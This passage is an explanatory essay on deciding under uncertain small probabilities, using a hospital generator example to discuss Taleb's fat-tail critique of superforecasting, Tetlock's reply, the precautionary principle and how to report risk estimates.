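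If Farah can decide again each winter, she can take past winters into account. At a rent of 25,000 dollars, she should rent at first and stop after 13 winters without a cut, when her estimated chance of one drops below 2.5 percent.

*Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) explains a 1998 model by Peter Sozou in which the unknown rate can be any positive number, rather than one of two values, with high rates less likely than low ones. In this model, if the average rate is 3 percent a year, the chance of no event in t years is 1/(1 + 0.03t), or about 63 percent over 20 years. The wider the uncertainty about a constant rate, the more treating the average as the true rate overstates the long-run risk.

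### Taleb's objection: how large is the loss?

So far L has been a known sum, but for pandemics, wars and financial crashes it is unknown. This is the central issue in a dispute between Nassim Taleb and the researchers behind superforecasting. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) call superforecasting a "masquerade" when people use it to assess extreme risks. A forecaster who gives a 1 percent chance to a pandemic that kills over a million people has not estimated whether it would kill 2 million or 200 million.

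Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, express the missing part as a formula. If P(x) is the probability of a loss greater than x, then the expected loss from events larger than some threshold K is

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K upward.

The first term treats every event as though it stopped at K, and the integral adds the damage beyond K. Under a bell curve the integral is small. For an event with a 1 percent chance, it adds about 14 percent to the first term. Under a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which very large events are much more common, the integral can be several times the first term. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, calculates that for the 80/20 distribution, in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the land, the total is more than seven times the first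 term.

Suppose 1 million dollars is only the smallest loss a long power cut could cause, and larger losses follow the 80/20 pattern. The average loss is then about 7 million dollars. With the rent back at 30,000 dollars, Farah's threshold falls from 3 percent to 0.4 percent. She should therefore rent whether the chance is 1 or 5 percent.

How quickly larger death tolls become less likely can matter more than whether the risk is 1 or 5 percent. Suppose a pandemic kills at least a million people and at most 8 billion. If doubling the death toll roughly halves the chance of exceeding it, the average toll is about 9 million. If doubling it cuts that chance by only about 30 percent, the average is about 89 million. Taleb and colleagues put historical pandemics in a class where the chance falls more slowly than in the first case. The average for that class would be infinite if there were no limit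 on the number of deaths.

Someone can get a yes-or-no forecast right and still make a disastrous decision. In Taleb's account, Morgan Stanley tried to protect itself against a housing "collapse" in 2007 with positions that would gain from a mild fall in prices but lose heavily from a large one.

#### Can it be sensible to overestimate rare events?

Taleb also uses the argument to defend people who seem to overestimate rare events. Psychologists have asked people how often floods, tornadoes and botulism kill, and found their answers too high. Taleb suggests that people may not separate the probability of such events from the harm they do. Under the 80/20 distribution, someone who treats a 1 percent chance as 7 percent would give the expected harm about the right weight.

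This shows that an overestimate could be sensible, but it doesn't show that the people in those studies were thinking about expected harm. It also can't explain why longshots are overpriced on Kalshi, where each contract pays one dollar however large the event turns out to be. Reporting a probability that already includes severity can also cause errors in practice. If Farah's engineer says 7 percent for this reason, and she multiplies it by an average loss of 7 million, she counts the large losses twice.

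#### What a tournament can't test

Scores for yes-or-no forecasts stabilize fairly quickly because each outcome counts as 0 or 1, but average losses may not. Taleb and colleagues calculate that under the 80/20 distribution it takes about 10¹⁴ observations to estimate an average as reliably as 30 observations would under a bell curve. No tournament record is nearly that long, so a good Brier score is no evidence that the forecaster can judge the size of a catastrophe.

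They prefer extreme value theory, which estimates the shape of the tail from the largest events on record. Dutch engineers use it to set the height of dykes, but it can't be applied to a new technology, which has no past extremes. For threats that multiply and could affect a whole society, such as contagious diseases, they also want "evidence of no harm" before anyone takes the risk.

In their 2023 paper, Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 percent makes a difference in any practical situation. Under the C/L rule, it matters only to a government whose threshold lies between 15 and 17 percent, and such governments must be rare. A change from 1 to 5 percent affects many more decisions, because C/L can vary fivefold within that range.

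### The forecasters' reply

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, a response to the 2020 paper, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers say that their programme set out to improve analysts' answers to questions that would soon resolve, not to measure extreme losses. They also argue that extreme caution rests on probabilities that nobody has stated. Anyone can invent a worst case for genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, and a society that refuses to judge how likely these stories are gives every alarmed group a veto. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some risk claims are frivolous, and deciding which ones requires a judgment of probability.

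Tetlock and colleagues propose that forecasters estimate how likely each threat is and policymakers decide how many false alarms they will accept. The table shows their rough illustration of what forecasting skill contributes on questions like those IARPA asked.

| Share of real threats that trigger an alarm | False-alarm rate with superforecasters | False-alarm rate with regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
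| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

A policymaker who is content to catch half of the threats can halve the false alarms by using better forecasters, but one who insists on catching 99 percent will raise the alarm almost every time with either group of forecasters. These figures partly support Taleb, because the more catastrophic the threat, the less a policymaker gains from this amount of extra skill.

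Tetlock and colleagues also concede that, for sound statistical reasons, the benefit of their methods should fall toward zero as events get rarer. Nobody has tested how rare an event has to be before the methods stop helping.

They ask what a prudent US president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019 if early warnings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 to 10 percent. The threshold rule gives part of the answer. Measures costing less than 1 percent of the damage expected from a pandemic, perhaps including a larger stock of masks, were already worth taking. The warnings would also have justified measures costing between 1 and 10 percent of that damage.

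Taleb's argument shows that the loss may be more uncertain than the probability, though the calculation still needs both. A hospital can put an upper limit on the loss from a power cut, so Farah has good reason to want a better estimate of its chance. Someone planning for pandemics may learn more from studying how bad they get.

### Treating 1 percent as 5 to be safe

Another response to uncertainty is to assume the higher figure. The precautionary principle holds that society should guard against serious harm without waiting for scientific certainty. According to Morris, some of its advocates argue that if forecasters may be unable to tell a 0.001 percent risk of catastrophe from a 0.000001 percent risk, society should treat both as 0.001 percent. By the same reasoning, Farah should act on 5 percent.

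Averaging the estimates already provides most of the caution that the precautionary rule would. Someone evenly split between 0.001 and 0.000001 percent should use about 0.0005 percent, half the larger figure. The precautionary rule is much more cautious than averaging only when there is good reason to favour the smaller figure, and following it then means ignoring that reason.

Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris's post, adds that the errors are probably mostly overestimates. People are much more likely to say 0.001 percent when they believe 0.000001 percent than the reverse, because they rarely think about such small numbers. If so, rounding up makes the overestimate worse.

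Rounding up also gets expensive when a society does it for every risk. Suppose a city faces 100 separate risks, half with a 1 percent chance of happening and half with a 5 percent chance. Each would cost the city 1 million dollars if it happened and 40,000 dollars to prevent. If the city treats them all as 5 percent risks, it spends 4 million dollars to prevent average losses of 3 million. The OECD also reports criticism that governments apply the precautionary principle inconsistently and that it can stifle innovation.

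Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, shows that the principle has a problem besides expense. Most defenders accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits, and they also want to ignore very small risks or very small differences between risks. Stefánsson proves that these positions conflict with basic requirements for a good decision rule. The proofs need only a ranking of likelihoods, though numerical probabilities make them easier to follow.

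Suppose a government's policy carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and the government ignores any change in that risk of less than one percentage point. It switches to a policy with a 1.5 percent risk in return for a large benefit, then to one with a 2 percent risk for another, and so on up to 5 percent. It prefers each policy to the one before. But the rise from 1 to 5 percent is too big to ignore, so it also prefers the first policy to the last, and its preferences are circular.

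A fixed limit avoids that circularity, but risks that each fall below the limit can exceed it together. Suppose a regulator accepts any chemical with less than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Ten chemicals with a 0.2 percent chance each would all pass, although together they carry a risk of about 2 percent. To apply the limit consistently, the regulator would have to consider all at once every chemical that anyone will ever submit.

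Defenders of the precautionary principle can answer Stefánsson's argument by rejecting one of its conditions, for example by refusing all trade-offs, but few people live by such a rule. Stefánsson notes that most people welcome AI research for safer roads and better diagnoses, despite scholars' warnings about catastrophe. Weighing expected losses against benefits largely avoids both problems, because every risk counts, however small, and small risks add up almost in proportion. But this method requires numbers, and people often turn to the precautionary principle to avoid using them.

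### How to report a small probability

Suppose Farah's engineer finds that long power cuts hit similar hospitals in 6 of 200 recorded winters. The engineer could accurately summarize this as 3 percent, but the hospital's board needs more information to decide.

The board needs a range and an explanation of what the range covers. The 95 percent interval for 6 cases in 200 is 1.1 to 6.4 percent, if the cuts were independent. A range can also describe how far experts disagree, as with the two groups' medians for extinction from AI, or how uncertain one person is. The board needs the average as well as the range, because someone who thinks 1 percent is much more likely than 5 should act differently from someone who thinks the two are equally likely.

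The engineer should also state the basis of the number. Stefánsson endorses the advice that analysts say whether a probability comes from long-run frequencies or from less complete information. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives a political reason for doing so. A government that acts on a probability has to justify it to the public, unlike someone offering odds on a horse race. If the figure is well below 1 percent and comes from an argument instead of observed frequencies, the report should include the chance that the argument is wrong.

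The record of a forecast should include the exact question (how long a power cut has to last, and between which dates), whether the person answered in percentages or as "1 in X", and what precautions the forecast assumes. Suppose the chance of a cut is 5 percent if the power company does nothing and 1 percent if it trims the trees along the line, and a forecaster thinks the company is equally likely to trim or not. The forecaster will correctly say 3 percent, but a company deciding whether to trim needs to know that trimming lowers the risk by four percentage points. Morris recommends asking forecasters for a separate estimate for each policy, which a government can put directly into a cost-benefit calculation.

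Finally, the engineer should check whether the decision changes within the range. With 1 million dollars at stake, a generator that costs 5,000 dollars to rent is worth it at both 1.1 and 6.4 percent, while one that costs 100,000 dollars isn't worth it at either. At 30,000 dollars, the decision depends on where the true probability falls in the range, and the board may want to pay for a better estimate.
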